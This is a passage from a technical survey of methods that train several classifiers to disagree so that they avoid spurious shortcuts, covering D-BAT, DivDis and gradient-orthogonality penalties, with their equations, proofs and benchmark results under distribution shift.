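In D-BAT, the best α ranged from 1 down to 10⁻⁶. Pagliardini and colleagues found that large networks needed smaller values, because they can more easily learn to disagree on the target data without using a new feature to classify the source data. Smaller values also worked better when the target data resembled the source data. If the first model is already right on most target inputs, a large α forces the second model to make mistakes.

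### The agreement loss

For two classes, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two models assign to label 1 on a target input. The agreement loss for that input is

A = −log [ p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂ ].

If someone drew one label at random from each model's output, the expression in brackets would be the probability that the two labels differ. With natural logarithms, some values are:

| p₁ | p₂ | Probability that the labels differ | Agreement loss |
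|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | any value | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss grows without limit as both models become certain of the same label. When the first model gives both labels equal probability on an input, the loss is 0.69 whatever the second model predicts, so that input has no influence on the second model's training. The more confident the first model is, the more strongly the loss pushes the second towards the opposite label.

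The loss is a sum over single inputs, so it works on small batches, whereas DivDis's independence penalty requires label proportions over many inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues also argue that independence is the wrong goal. In their version of the square, the target points lie only in the two empty quadrants, where "right of centre" and "below centre" always give opposite labels. With "below centre" as the first model, the independence penalty favours the diagonal boundary, while the agreement loss favours "right of centre". This objection depends on where the target points lie. If the target points cover the whole square, "right" and "below" are independent, and D-BAT's two terms conflict in the source quadrants.

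When there are more than two classes, D-BAT keeps the class that one of the models predicts and merges all the others into a second class. Rosenfeld and Garg criticised the loss D-BAT uses in this case because it isn't convex, which makes it harder to optimise reliably, and because it can be small even when the models agree. They proposed a replacement that produced somewhat more disagreement between the models in their experiments.

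Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, then proved that with three or more classes this replacement can miss the true maximum, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. They also proved that the loss −log(1 − p) avoids the problem, where p is the second model's probability for the class that the first one predicts. This loss is the same as D-BAT's when the first model is certain of its answer, and it is algebraically identical to the version of D-BAT's loss that Rosenfeld and Garg had tested and rejected.

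Experiments haven't settled which loss produces more disagreement. Rosenfeld and Garg found more on average with their own loss, but when Marchant and colleagues reran that setup, they found more with −log(1 − p) in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With two classes, the two losses are the same.

### Training the models in sequence

The worst-case argument applies to either model, so in principle both could train together, each fitting the source data and contradicting the other. Pagliardini and colleagues tried this and found it unstable. A plausible reason is that every update to one model changes the answers that the other has to contradict. D-BAT therefore trains the models in sequence:

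1. Train h₁ on the source data in the ordinary way, then stop changing it.
2. Start h₂ from new random weights. At each step, compute its classification loss on source examples and its agreement loss with h₁ on target inputs, and adjust only the weights of h₂.
3. For a third or later model, average the agreement loss over all the earlier ones.

Joint training did sometimes work, but it could also miss the simplest rule. Pagliardini and colleagues tested both procedures on a two-dimensional problem in which a straight line separates the classes along one coordinate, while separating them along the other takes a more complicated boundary. Sequential training returned the straight line and a more complicated boundary. Joint training returned two boundaries, both more complicated than the line. The user doesn't know which feature is spurious, so the simplest rule may be the right one, and sequential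 training always keeps it.

### A proof for two features

Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simple setting, that D-BAT's second model learns a new feature by contradicting the first. Each input has a colour c and a shape s, both 0 or 1. In the source data, colour, shape and label are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The first model has learned colour, so it answers 1 exactly when c = 1. According to the theorem, the second model then answers 1 exactly when s = 1, regardless of colour.

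The proof considers the two inputs where colour and shape conflict. When c = 1 and s = 0, the first model outputs 1, so the agreement loss is lowest if the second outputs 0. When c = 0 and s = 1, the loss is lowest if the second outputs 1. In both cases the second model's output equals the shape. Where colour and shape match, fitting the source data already makes its output equal the shape.

The theorem's target distribution differs from the one used in its proof. The theorem takes the target data to be uniform over all combinations of colour, shape and label that never occur in the source data. In two of these six combinations, colour and shape match but the label is different. The agreement loss doesn't use the label, so a third of the target inputs are identical to source inputs. On these, every second model that fits the source data perfectly must agree with the first, which makes its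 agreement loss infinite. The objective therefore doesn't distinguish a model that uses shape from any other candidate.

The proof in the appendix omits these matching inputs without comment and gives the two conflicting inputs a weight of one half each. This gap is easy to fix by assuming that the target data contain only conflicting inputs.

Another option is to keep the stated distribution and use the penalty that D-BAT applies in practice. The second model still classifies the conflicting inputs by shape, but its probability for the correct label on the matching inputs drops to 3/(3 + α). That is 75% when α = 1, and when α is greater than 3 the model misclassifies the source data. This is why α needs to be small when the data overlap.

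The theorem also depends on having only two features. Suppose texture also predicts the source labels. A second model that contradicts colour whenever the three features are not all equal must answer 0 when colour and shape are 1 and texture is 0, so it isn't following shape. It must also answer 0 when colour and texture are 1 and shape is 0, so it isn't following texture either. Contradicting colour in all these cases therefore produces a complicated rule that uses all three features. If D-BAT finds a single new feature in real images, the network's simplicity bias must be contributing. Pagliardini and colleagues similarly describe their aim as finding a good rule among the few simplest ones.

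### Accuracy after the shift

"Agree to Disagree" tests D-BAT with unlabelled images from the test distribution and, in a harder case, with unlabelled images from elsewhere, such as images of other object classes or images from another hospital.

Three of the datasets, Colored-MNIST, MNIST-CIFAR and MNIST-Fashion, have a complete spurious correlation. In Colored-MNIST, each digit has its own colour in the source data and a random colour in the test data. MNIST-Fashion has a coat or dress where MNIST-CIFAR has a car or truck. Waterbirds is the standard version. Office-Home contains pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object. Its source data are product pictures and clip art, and its test data are photographs.

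The table gives test accuracy for a single model.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data from the test distribution | Ordinary training, second setup | D-BAT, unlabelled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| MNIST-Fashion | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – | – |
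| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

Pagliardini and colleagues chose the better of the two models by accuracy on labelled validation images. For every dataset except Camelyon17, these images came from the test distribution, so choosing a model this way requires some target labels.

On Colored-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion, the second model clearly learned the harder feature, even when the unlabelled images showed different classes from the source data. For that test on Colored-MNIST, the source data contained only the digits 0 to 4, and the unlabelled data contained 5 to 9 in random colours.

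MNIST-CIFAR shows the limits of this. When the unlabelled data paired digits with cars or trucks, accuracy rose from chance to 73.3%, about the same as DivDis reached on its version of the dataset. When the photographs showed other classes, such as frogs and cats, accuracy rose only to 58.0%. Contradicting the digit classifier on a picture of a frog apparently does little to teach a network to tell cars from trucks. Digits and clothes have simpler shapes, so what a network learns from one class may carry over more easily to another.

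The Waterbirds figures are average accuracies on a test set in which half the birds of each type are over the "wrong" background. They aren't comparable with the worst-group accuracies reported for DivDis.

On Office-Home, D-BAT improved a single model by at most 0.7 points, which is within the variation between runs. Averaging two models' predictions gave D-BAT a similarly small lead over an ordinary ensemble, and the lead widened when Pagliardini and colleagues trained up to five models. Office-Home has 65 classes and no known dominant shortcut, so contradicting one model may not steer the next towards any particular better rule.

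The strongest evidence on a natural shift comes from Camelyon17. D-BAT improved on ordinary training by 12.8 points with unlabelled patches from the test hospital, and by 8.5 points, to 88.8%, with patches from the separate validation hospital. The second result is the fairer one to compare with DivDis's 90.4%, since DivDis also used unlabelled patches from the validation hospital.

Comparisons with other published methods are less reliable. Pagliardini and colleagues took those methods' scores from a benchmark study in which ordinary training scored almost ten points lower than the 80.3% it reached in their own setup. The best α on Camelyon17 was 10⁻⁶, the smallest value they tried. With a penalty this weak, some of the improvement may come simply from running images from another hospital through the network during training.

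### Disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar input

Models that fit the same data but contradict each other elsewhere can also show when an input is unfamiliar. If one model gives "tumour" a probability of 98% and another gives it 2%, each is confident, but their average is 50%. A user who sees only the average knows not to rely on the prediction. Models in an ordinary ensemble often share the same shortcut, so they can all be confidently wrong about the same input.

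Pagliardini and colleagues tested this first on handwritten digits. They trained pairs of small networks to tell 0s from 1s, with the digits 2 to 9 as unlabelled target data. They then made artificial test images by taking a picture of a 0 and a picture of a 1 and computing, pixel by pixel,

t × (the 1) + (1 − t) × (the 0)

for values of t from −1 to 2. At t = 0 and t = 1 the result is a real digit. In between it is a blend, and outside that range it is an exaggerated image unlike anything in the source data. A good measure of uncertainty should be low at the two real digits and high everywhere else.

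Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the middle, where their answer changed from 0 to 1, and were confident about the exaggerated images. D-BAT ensembles were uncertain about the exaggerated images too. All the ensembles classified about 99% of real test digits correctly. The amount of uncertainty varied a lot between D-BAT runs, because training makes the models contradict each other on the digits 2 to 9, and whether they also do so on exaggerated images depends on which rules they happen to learn.

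In the second test, Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and gave D-BAT the other five as unlabelled data. They then tested on images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 90%, as did networks using Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and comparing the outputs. D-BAT's probabilities were mostly below 70%. Its accuracy on the five learned classes was 91.2%, against 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

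This test is easier than it may seem, because CIFAR-100 images are small photographs much like the unlabelled ones that D-BAT used in training. The paper's histograms also show confidence only on unfamiliar images. To set a useful threshold, a user also needs to know how far confidence on familiar images stays above it.

Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, measured that separation directly, without a separate collection of unlabelled images. They worked with satellite pictures and spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. They froze a trained backbone, attached five heads, and trained every head to give the correct labels for clean images. On blurred copies of the same images, used without labels, training increased the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average distance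 between each head's probabilities and the mean of all five.

Anumasa and colleagues chose blur after testing several kinds of distortion on five independently trained networks. Strong blur raised the uncertainty of the networks' averaged prediction about tenfold while preserving the coarse layout of the scene. Unlike D-BAT's agreement loss, the divergence has a maximum, so a few inputs can't dominate training. This limit and the frozen backbone may help explain why the heads could train together.

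Each system was trained on the EuroSAT image collection and tested on how well its confidence separated EuroSAT images from those in other collections. A system with three backbones and five heads on each had about 38% fewer weights than an ordinary ensemble of five networks. The control had the same three backbones and fifteen heads but no disagreement term. The table gives the AUC for two backbone designs and two unfamiliar collections, UCM and AID.

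| Backbone and unfamiliar collection | Ordinary ensemble of five | Heads without disagreement | Heads with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikformer, UCM | 94.8% | 95.1% | 97.1% |
| Spikformer, AID | 95.4% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| ResNet19, UCM | 91.8% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| ResNet19, AID | 92.8% | 92.6% | 93.1% |

Comparison with the control shows that the disagreement term itself helped, by 0.5 to 2 points. The gain was smaller for ResNet19 and didn't hold at every threshold. Anumasa and colleagues also tested images whose classes overlap with EuroSAT's. They scored each image by how much the predictions disagreed and set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. With ResNet19, the system trained to disagree accepted 39.5% of the unfamiliar images, the control 36.0%, and the ordinary ensemble 31.2%.

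Disagreement can also reveal a harmful shift in a batch of data, even when no single input stands out. An existing test, Detectron, trains a new model to contradict a deployed one on recent unlabelled inputs while fitting the old labelled data. The test reports a shift if the new model disagrees far more often than it could on inputs from the source distribution. Marchant and colleagues applied it to heart-disease records with five levels of severity. With only ten recent records, the original loss detected the shift with an AUC of 0.82, and replacing it with −log(1 − p) raised the AUC to 0.91. With fifty records, both losses detected the shift almost perfectly.

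## Can models be made to differ through the inputs they respond to?

DivDis and D-BAT compare models by their predictions, so they need target inputs on which those predictions can differ. Other researchers have compared models by their input gradients, which show what each model responds to. These gradients can differ even on the labelled source data, where all the models make the same predictions.

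A model's input gradient has one entry for each number in the input, such as each pixel of a grey-scale image. Each entry is the rate at which the model's score for a label changes as that number increases. On the square, a model that scores points by how far right they lie has the gradient (1, 0), because moving right raises the score and moving up or down doesn't change it. A model that scores points by how far down they lie has the gradient (0, −1). These two gradients are at right angles everywhere, including in the two source quadrants, where both models match every label. A training procedure can therefore distinguish the models without any points from the empty quadrants.

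The usual penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients of two models f and g:

cos²(∇f, ∇g) = (∇f · ∇g)² / (‖∇f‖² ‖∇g‖²).

It is 0 for "right" and "below", 1/2 for "right" and the diagonal boundary, and 1 for "right" and either itself or "left". DivDis's mutual information ranks these pairs in the same order.

### From right angles to independence

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, derived this penalty from a statistical idea. Take one input x and add a small random change δ, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. For a small enough change,

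f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ δ · ∇f(x), and g(x + δ) − g(x) ≈ δ · ∇g(x).

Both differences are then Gaussian, and their correlation is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Their mutual information is

−½ ln(1 − cos²(∇f, ∇g)).

This quantity is zero when the gradients are at a right angle, half a bit when they are at 45 degrees, and grows without limit as they line up. Orthogonal gradients therefore make the two models' responses to small random changes statistically independent. This independence applies close to each source input, whereas DivDis encourages independence across a collection of target inputs.

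The training loss is the sum of the models' classification losses and the squared cosines for all pairs of models, averaged over the source data. Minimising it requires second derivatives, and Ross and colleagues found that training took about one and a half times as long as it did for ordinary networks.

They tested the method on five standard tabular datasets, training on the half of the examples nearest the centre and testing on the rest. Compared with ordinary ensembles, the method raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.96 on one dataset and from 0.92 to 0.96 on another, but the difference was at most 0.01 on the other three. They also used it to predict deaths in intensive care. The penalty made no difference with over a million patient records, but raised AUC from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000.

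High creatinine is a sign of kidney failure, but the ordinary networks tended to associate it with a lower risk of death, which confused the clinicians who looked at them. Other measurements, such as blood urea nitrogen, carry much of the same information. In one of the models with orthogonal gradients, higher creatinine raised the predicted risk, as the clinicians expected.

A weakness of the penalty is that angles depend on how the input is encoded. Suppose a file records each point of the square by its horizontal coordinate u and the sum v of its two coordinates. "Right of centre" still has the gradient (1, 0), but height is now v − u, so "below centre" has the gradient (1, −1). The squared cosine is now 1/2, although neither rule has changed. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, instead call two features orthogonal if they are independent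 among inputs with the same label and together determine the whole input. Any smooth, reversible recoding preserves this relation, so two classifiers can be orthogonal in this sense and still incur a gradient penalty.

Xu and colleagues obtain the second classifier by dividing the odds from a classifier that uses all the evidence by the odds from the first classifier. If these odds are 12 to 1 and 3 to 1 for a label, the remaining evidence gives 4 to 1 (assuming equally common labels). This needs no gradients, but the first classifier must never be certain. Under a complete correlation, the first feature determines every source label, so the division fails in the case that diversification methods are meant for. It also fails if simplicity bias keeps the "full" classifier from using the second feature.

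### Why the first version needed so many models

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, applied a similar penalty to images, using the plain dot product of the gradients instead of the squared cosine. They argued that the penalty changes predictions away from the source data. Near a source input, a model's score is roughly its score at that input plus the gradient times the distance moved. Fitting the labels fixes the score at the source input for every model, while the penalty makes the gradients differ, so the models' predictions diverge as inputs move away from the source data. This approximation holds only near the source data, so it doesn't guarantee useful disagreement on images from a very different distribution.

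Teney and colleagues mainly tested their method on the collage dataset that Lee and colleagues later used for DivDis, in which any one of four tiles is enough to predict every training label. They first trained 32 ordinary networks from different seeds, and all of them used only the handwritten digit. They then used four test sets, each with a different tile determining the label, and averaged the accuracy of the best network on each. The ordinary networks averaged 62.7%, with near-perfect accuracy on the digit test set and roughly chance accuracy on the other three. With the penalty, the average rose to 73.7% for eight networks, 76.9% for 32 and 78.5% for 96. Networks trained on each tile alone averaged 83.9%.

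All these figures are for the best model in the set, chosen using the true test labels (oracle selection). This is a fair test of whether a set contains a good model, but a user would not have those labels. DivDis with four heads averaged 73.5% under the same kind of selection, about the same as eight models here, though DivDis also had unlabelled target images.

In the 2021 paper, training the models one after another, as D-BAT does, failed because each new model switched to another pixel of the same digit and never to a different tile. Training them all at once, with a penalty on every pair, worked much better. The opposite was true for D-BAT, probably because the two methods use different penalties. A network can change its gradient, and so lower the 2021 paper's penalty, by switching to a neighbouring pixel of the same digit. That switch wouldn't make it disagree with a digit classifier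 on a target image, as D-BAT requires.

The gains were smaller on photographs. In one dataset, the training images show, for example, people climbing rocks, and the test images show people climbing ice. The diversity penalty improved the best of 64 models from 64.9% to 67.1%, but penalizing the size of each model's gradient, without comparing models, reached 67.0%. A second test gave better evidence that diversity itself helps. Teney and colleagues chose the best model on a set of paintings and measured how well it detected horses and people in a separate collection of images. AUC was 74.6% for the best ordinary model and 79.7% with the diversity penalty, and none of the penalties on single models exceeded 76.3%.

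### Keeping gradients on the data manifold

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues returned to the collages to find out why the method needed so many models. They prepared the images differently and used a smaller network, which made the problem harder. Eight models now averaged only 64.2% with the dot-product penalty and 63.0% with the squared cosine. Reaching 79.2% with the dot product took 128 models, and 1,024 models reached only 71.9% with the squared cosine.

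Maps of the input gradients showed that each model responded to one or a few isolated pixels. These solutions satisfy the penalty because models that use different pixels have orthogonal gradients. A collage in this experiment has 256 pixels, so up to 256 gradients can be mutually orthogonal, and most of them don't correspond to any feature a person would recognise.

Natural images, however, vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together and one pixel rarely changes by itself. These images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. Researchers call this part the data manifold, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary within it.

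Models can satisfy the penalty by differing only in directions in which the data never vary. Suppose each input has coordinates x, y and z, but z is always zero in real data. One model computes x + z and another computes x − z. Their gradients, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), are at right angles, so the penalty is zero. But both models compute x on every real input, so they classify real data identically. Ross and colleagues had demonstrated the problem on data from a curved surface in three dimensions, where the ordinary penalty barely separated the models' boundaries on the surface.

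Their remedy was to project each gradient onto the manifold before comparing angles. In the example, both gradients become (1, 0, 0), and the penalty correctly rises to 1. When Teney and colleagues tried this on networks with a hidden layer, training failed. They replaced the projection with a second penalty, which is the squared distance between a gradient and its projection:

L_manifold = ‖proj(x, ∇f(x)) − ∇f(x)‖².

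This discourages a model from responding to changes that don't occur in real data. In the example, both penalties can be zero at once only if one model uses x and the other uses y, or if the models use perpendicular mixtures of x and y.

Computing the projection requires a description of the manifold, which Teney and colleagues learned from unlabelled images. One version used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions along which the images vary most. The other used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. Unlike PCA, a VAE can follow a curved manifold. For the collages, the unlabelled images included the test sets, where the four tiles vary separately. The method therefore uses target data, but only to learn how images vary, and it never compares the models' answers on those images.

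With both penalties, eight models averaged 76.2% using the VAE and 72.3% using PCA. The table gives the best model's accuracy for each tile.

| Collage experiment (2022 version) | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 8 models | 99.8% | 50.0% | about 50% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Squared cosine, 1,024 models | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% | 71.9% |
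| Dot product, 128 models | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Squared cosine and manifold penalty, 8 models | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 84.8% |
| Networks trained on that tile | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 85.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the manifold penalty made the method far more efficient but no more accurate than 128 models without it. The penalty also changed which parts of the image the models used. Their gradients now covered connected regions, usually within one tile, although these networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. That information came from the unlabelled images, through the manifold, which matters for any claim that such models find natural concepts by themselves.

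Teney and colleagues got good results with 4 to 24 models. At least four models are needed to cover the four tiles separately, and larger sets divided the tiles into finer features. Accuracy fell beyond 24 models, which is close to the intrinsic dimension of 23.8 estimated from distances between neighbouring images. The theory predicts this agreement, because a space of D dimensions can have at most D mutually perpendicular directions.

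The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both descriptions of the manifold were designed to have 24 dimensions. A 25th model could not have satisfied both penalties exactly, whatever the true dimension of the data. The experiment confirms that the limit applies, but it doesn't independently measure how many distinct solutions the collages allow.

### Fine-tuning and merging the models

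The penalties help separate the models, but they also limit how well each one can use its feature. Teney and colleagues therefore switch the penalties off after the first stage and use masking to keep the models different. For each training image, they assign every pixel to the model with the largest gradient at that pixel. Each model then trains further on a masked version of the image, in which its own pixels are intact and all the others have random values from other images. A model that has specialised in the house number now gets only the house number as usable input, so it can't go back to relying on the digit.

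This step raised the average from 76.2% to 84.8%, close to the 85.5% for networks trained on each tile alone. Most of the gain was on clothing, where accuracy rose by 20 points. Apparently the first stage only had to locate each feature roughly. The paper does not report the same fine-tuning for the 128 models trained without the manifold penalty, so the gap between 84.8% and 79.2% can't be attributed to the manifold alone.

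The last stage combines models, which is useful when several of them have each found a fragment of the same feature. It takes the two models that are most accurate on labelled validation images from the shifted distribution, merges their masks so that a pixel is visible if either model uses it, and trains a new network from scratch with the merged mask. After three rounds of merging, the average accuracy was 85.4%. Averaging the original models' predictions, as an ordinary ensemble does, failed completely on the collages. Three of the four tiles carry random information in each test set, so the models that use them outvote the one that doesn't.

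### Alternative classifiers inside a frozen network

The collages were built to have several solutions. To look for multiple solutions in real data, Teney and colleagues used Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task with slides from a new hospital. They took an image network that the benchmark's creators had already trained and froze its weights. For each tissue patch, this network produces 1,024 numbers, which a final linear classifier combines to label the patch "tumour" or "normal". They retrained only this classifier.

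The method is simple for a linear classifier. The input gradient is the weight vector, which is the same for every patch, so orthogonal gradients mean orthogonal weight vectors. Projecting the weights onto the manifold before comparing them worked here, although it had failed on the collages. PCA was accurate enough for the projection.

Ordinary retraining of the classifier from different seeds gave nearly the same accuracy each time, 68.4% on the test hospital. The orthogonality penalty produced some classifiers that were more accurate than that and some that were less accurate. The table shows the best of 12, again by oracle selection, both for the network featured in the paper and averaged over all ten of the benchmark's networks, which differ only in their random seeds.

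| Classifier on frozen features | Featured network | Average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| Orthogonal gradients | 74.6% | 73.3% |
| Orthogonal gradients, projected onto the PCA manifold | 81.6% | 76.8% |
| The same, with fine-tuning and merging | 82.5% | 77.6% |

The featured network had the second-largest gain of the ten. Gains ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points, and final accuracy from 63.7% to 84.3%. The average gain of about seven points is still substantial for a method that changes only the last layer, but all ten networks stayed below the 90% or more that DivDis and D-BAT reached by training whole networks with unlabelled slides.

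Accuracy stopped improving at about 10 to 14 classifiers, and the estimated intrinsic dimension of the features was 12. Teney and colleagues gave the PCA manifold as many dimensions as there were classifiers, so the limit was not fixed in advance as it was for the collages. But each added classifier therefore came with an added dimension. Thirteen dimensions already captured 95% of the variation in the features, so accuracy may have levelled off because further dimensions contained little useful information.

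Some of the failure at new hospitals comes from how the last layer is trained. Better classifiers existed within the same fixed representation, so the network had already extracted features that work on the new slides, but ordinary training gave them too little weight. Underspecification therefore doesn't require millions of adjustable weights. Linear classifiers that use the same 1,024 fixed features can differ by many points in accuracy on the new hospital, and their accuracy on the old hospitals hardly indicates which is better.

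The worst of the ten networks reached only 63.7%, even with the best of its alternative classifiers, presumably because it had never encoded enough of what distinguishes tumours in the new slides. Unfreezing the shared network would not be a simple fix because, as Teney and colleagues point out, it could then copy one feature into several of its outputs. Each classifier would use a different copy, so their gradients would be orthogonal even though they all relied on the same feature.

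They also applied the method to yes-or-no questions about photographs, again with frozen image features. The best of three models improved from 66.5% to 72.5% on questions with unusual answers, but only from 70.4% to 71.9% on questions with common answers. The models often used different parts of the picture to reach the same answer. When the experiment covered all types of question, three models trained this way did no better than ordinary models on questions with unusual answers.

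### Separating features during training

All these methods compare the functions that models compute, by either their answers or their gradients. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to block the features that a network learns first, using only the labelled data. The method uses the singular value decomposition, which breaks a layer's weight matrix into components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. During training, a few components grow much faster than the others, and removing the weaker half from each layer barely changes what the network does. Yunis treats the strongest components as the simple features that the network tends to learn.

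The method trains a network, stores the three strongest input directions of every layer, and starts again from new random weights. If V is a matrix with the stored directions as its columns, each update to a layer's weights W becomes

∇W ← ∇W (I − V Vᵀ),

which removes any part of the update along those directions. Each round adds three more directions to the list, so later networks have to manage without everything that earlier ones relied on most.

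This worked on MNIST-CIFAR. In the first rounds, replacing the digit with one from the other class made nearly every prediction wrong, while replacing the photograph changed nothing. In later rounds, replacing the photograph caused errors on more than 60% of images. The strongest directions in the first layer initially looked like templates of the two digits, then like increasingly fine curves, and eventually included patterns in the photograph. Error on ordinary validation images also rose, because the photographs are harder to classify.

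Yunis also tried a version that treated all of a layer's weights as one long list and only required new updates to be orthogonal to the old lists. This version learned almost nothing about the photographs. With so many dimensions, a network can satisfy orthogonality without changing its behaviour. This is the same loophole found in the few-pixel models.

The loophole seems to have reappeared in larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles on ImageNet photographs and tested how well a linear classifier could use their features for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles scored 29.8% and ensembles trained by the new method scored 30.4%. Members of the new ensembles were also about as similar to one another as members of the ordinary ones, probably because the networks relearned the same features in a different arrangement.

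Penalising similarity between the networks' internal representations, using a measure that ignores such rearrangements, raised the score to 35.7%. The same penalty did not improve small language models trained on children's stories and tested on simple encyclopedia articles. Their representations became dissimilar, but the training signals from the next-word task stayed much the same, which suggests that their predictions had hardly changed. Yunis then went back to comparing outputs directly, rewarding the models for different predictions or giving extra weight to words that earlier models got wrong. None of these variants clearly beat an ordinary ensemble either.

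## What unlabelled data do these methods need?

DivDis and D-BAT tell models apart only by their predictions on unlabelled inputs, so the choice of those inputs limits what they can find.

If the target points in the square come only from the source quadrants, the mix rate of "right of centre" and "below centre" is zero. If the first model is "below centre", both methods then penalise "right of centre" exactly as much as they would a second copy of "below centre". Similarly, the methods can't use an archive of chest X-rays to separate a lung classifier from a drain classifier if every patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and nobody else does.

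The target data must therefore contain inputs on which the rules conflict. So Lee and colleagues used target data in which the features were not completely correlated, and Pagliardini and colleagues wrote that D-BAT needs "counterfactual correlations", meaning features in combinations that the source data lack. The best number of such inputs depends on the method.

### The best mix rate on the square

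Benoit and colleagues worked out the answer for straight boundaries through the centre of the square. They fixed the first model as "below centre" and varied the mix rate, the share of target points in the two empty quadrants. To compare only the losses, they trained DivDis's models one after the other, as D-BAT does.

If all the target points lie in the empty quadrants, the mix rate is 1. Pagliardini and colleagues used this case to argue against DivDis's independence penalty, and the analysis confirms their results. D-BAT recovers "right of centre" rather than "above centre", which contradicts the first model just as completely but doesn't fit the source labels. DivDis returns the diagonal boundary, which agrees with "below centre" on half of the target points and is therefore wrong on that half.

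If the target points cover the whole square evenly, the mix rate is one half. "Right of centre" is then independent of "below centre" and fits the source labels, so DivDis recovers it. This holds even if the boundaries aren't straight, because any model that fits the source labels agrees with "below centre" in the source quadrants, which hold half of the target points. To be independent of "below centre" overall, the model has to contradict it in the other two quadrants.

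D-BAT's loss, by contrast, is lowest when the second model disagrees with the first on every target point, including those in the source quadrants. Benoit and colleagues conclude that D-BAT returns "above centre".

| Target points | Mix rate | D-BAT's second model | DivDis's second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty quadrants only | 1 | "Right of centre" | Diagonal |
| Whole square | 1/2 | "Above centre" | "Right of centre" |

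"Above centre" gets every source label wrong, although D-BAT is supposed to fit the source data. The proof gets this answer by assuming that each model gives every label a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The agreement loss is then infinite at any target point where the two models agree, which outweighs any finite loss on the source data, however small the penalty weight α. But cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is also infinite when a model is certain and wrong. The argument therefore holds only if the source loss stays finite, as the share of errors does.

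With ordinary probabilities, the result depends on α, as in the colour and shape example. If the first model assigns probability 1 to its answers and the mix rate is one half, a flexible second model's best probability for the correct label in the source quadrants is 2/(2 + α). If α is 1, this is 67%, and the second model labels the whole square correctly, though without much confidence. If α is greater than 2, it gets the source labels wrong. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that, outside the idealised case, their conclusion requires a large α.

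D-BAT therefore fails here because it turns a constraint into a penalty. If training considered only models that fit the source data, "right of centre" would disagree most with "below centre" at both mix rates. DivDis fails at a mix rate of 1 for a different reason. The diagonal fits the source data perfectly, and the DivDis loss rewards it.

Between these two cases, DivDis's boundary turns gradually from the diagonal to the vertical as the mix rate m falls from 1 to 1/2. Its second model is wrong on a fraction m − 1/2 of the target points, or a quarter of them when m = 3/4. In the idealised proof, D-BAT switches to "above centre" as soon as the target data include part of the source quadrants. With real samples, D-BAT's boundary also turned gradually.

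Benoit and colleagues confirmed the pattern with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, using both straight boundaries and a small neural network. With the neural network, D-BAT misclassified source points at mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5. They had no proof for the usual form of DivDis, which trains its heads together. In their experiments, this form found both rules at a mix rate of 0.5 but missed the intended one at a mix rate of 1.

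### The same test on images

MNIST-CIFAR allows the same test on images, because an experimenter can choose how often a zero appears with a truck instead of a car. Benoit and colleagues always paired each digit with the same class of photograph in the source data, but varied the pairings in the unlabelled images. They then tested on images in which the digit and photograph were unrelated, using the photograph's class as the correct label.

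D-BAT again did best when every unlabelled image paired a digit with the "wrong" photograph, and DivDis did best when half of them did. At other mix rates, accuracy was up to 30 points lower than at each method's best. As the mix rate approached zero, the accuracy of both methods approached the 50% expected from guessing. Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST-Fashion, and training more models did not remove it.

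They also tried to reverse the drop by tuning the penalty weight. For each mix rate, they chose the weight that gave the best accuracy on labelled validation images without the correlation, which a user wouldn't normally have. Each method still did best at the same mix rate as before. Larger weights generally gave better accuracy, so the problem wasn't simply that a strong penalty had spoiled the fit to the source data. In theory, a small weight lets D-BAT find the right rule at a mix rate of one half, but it may be too weak to make a network learn the harder feature.

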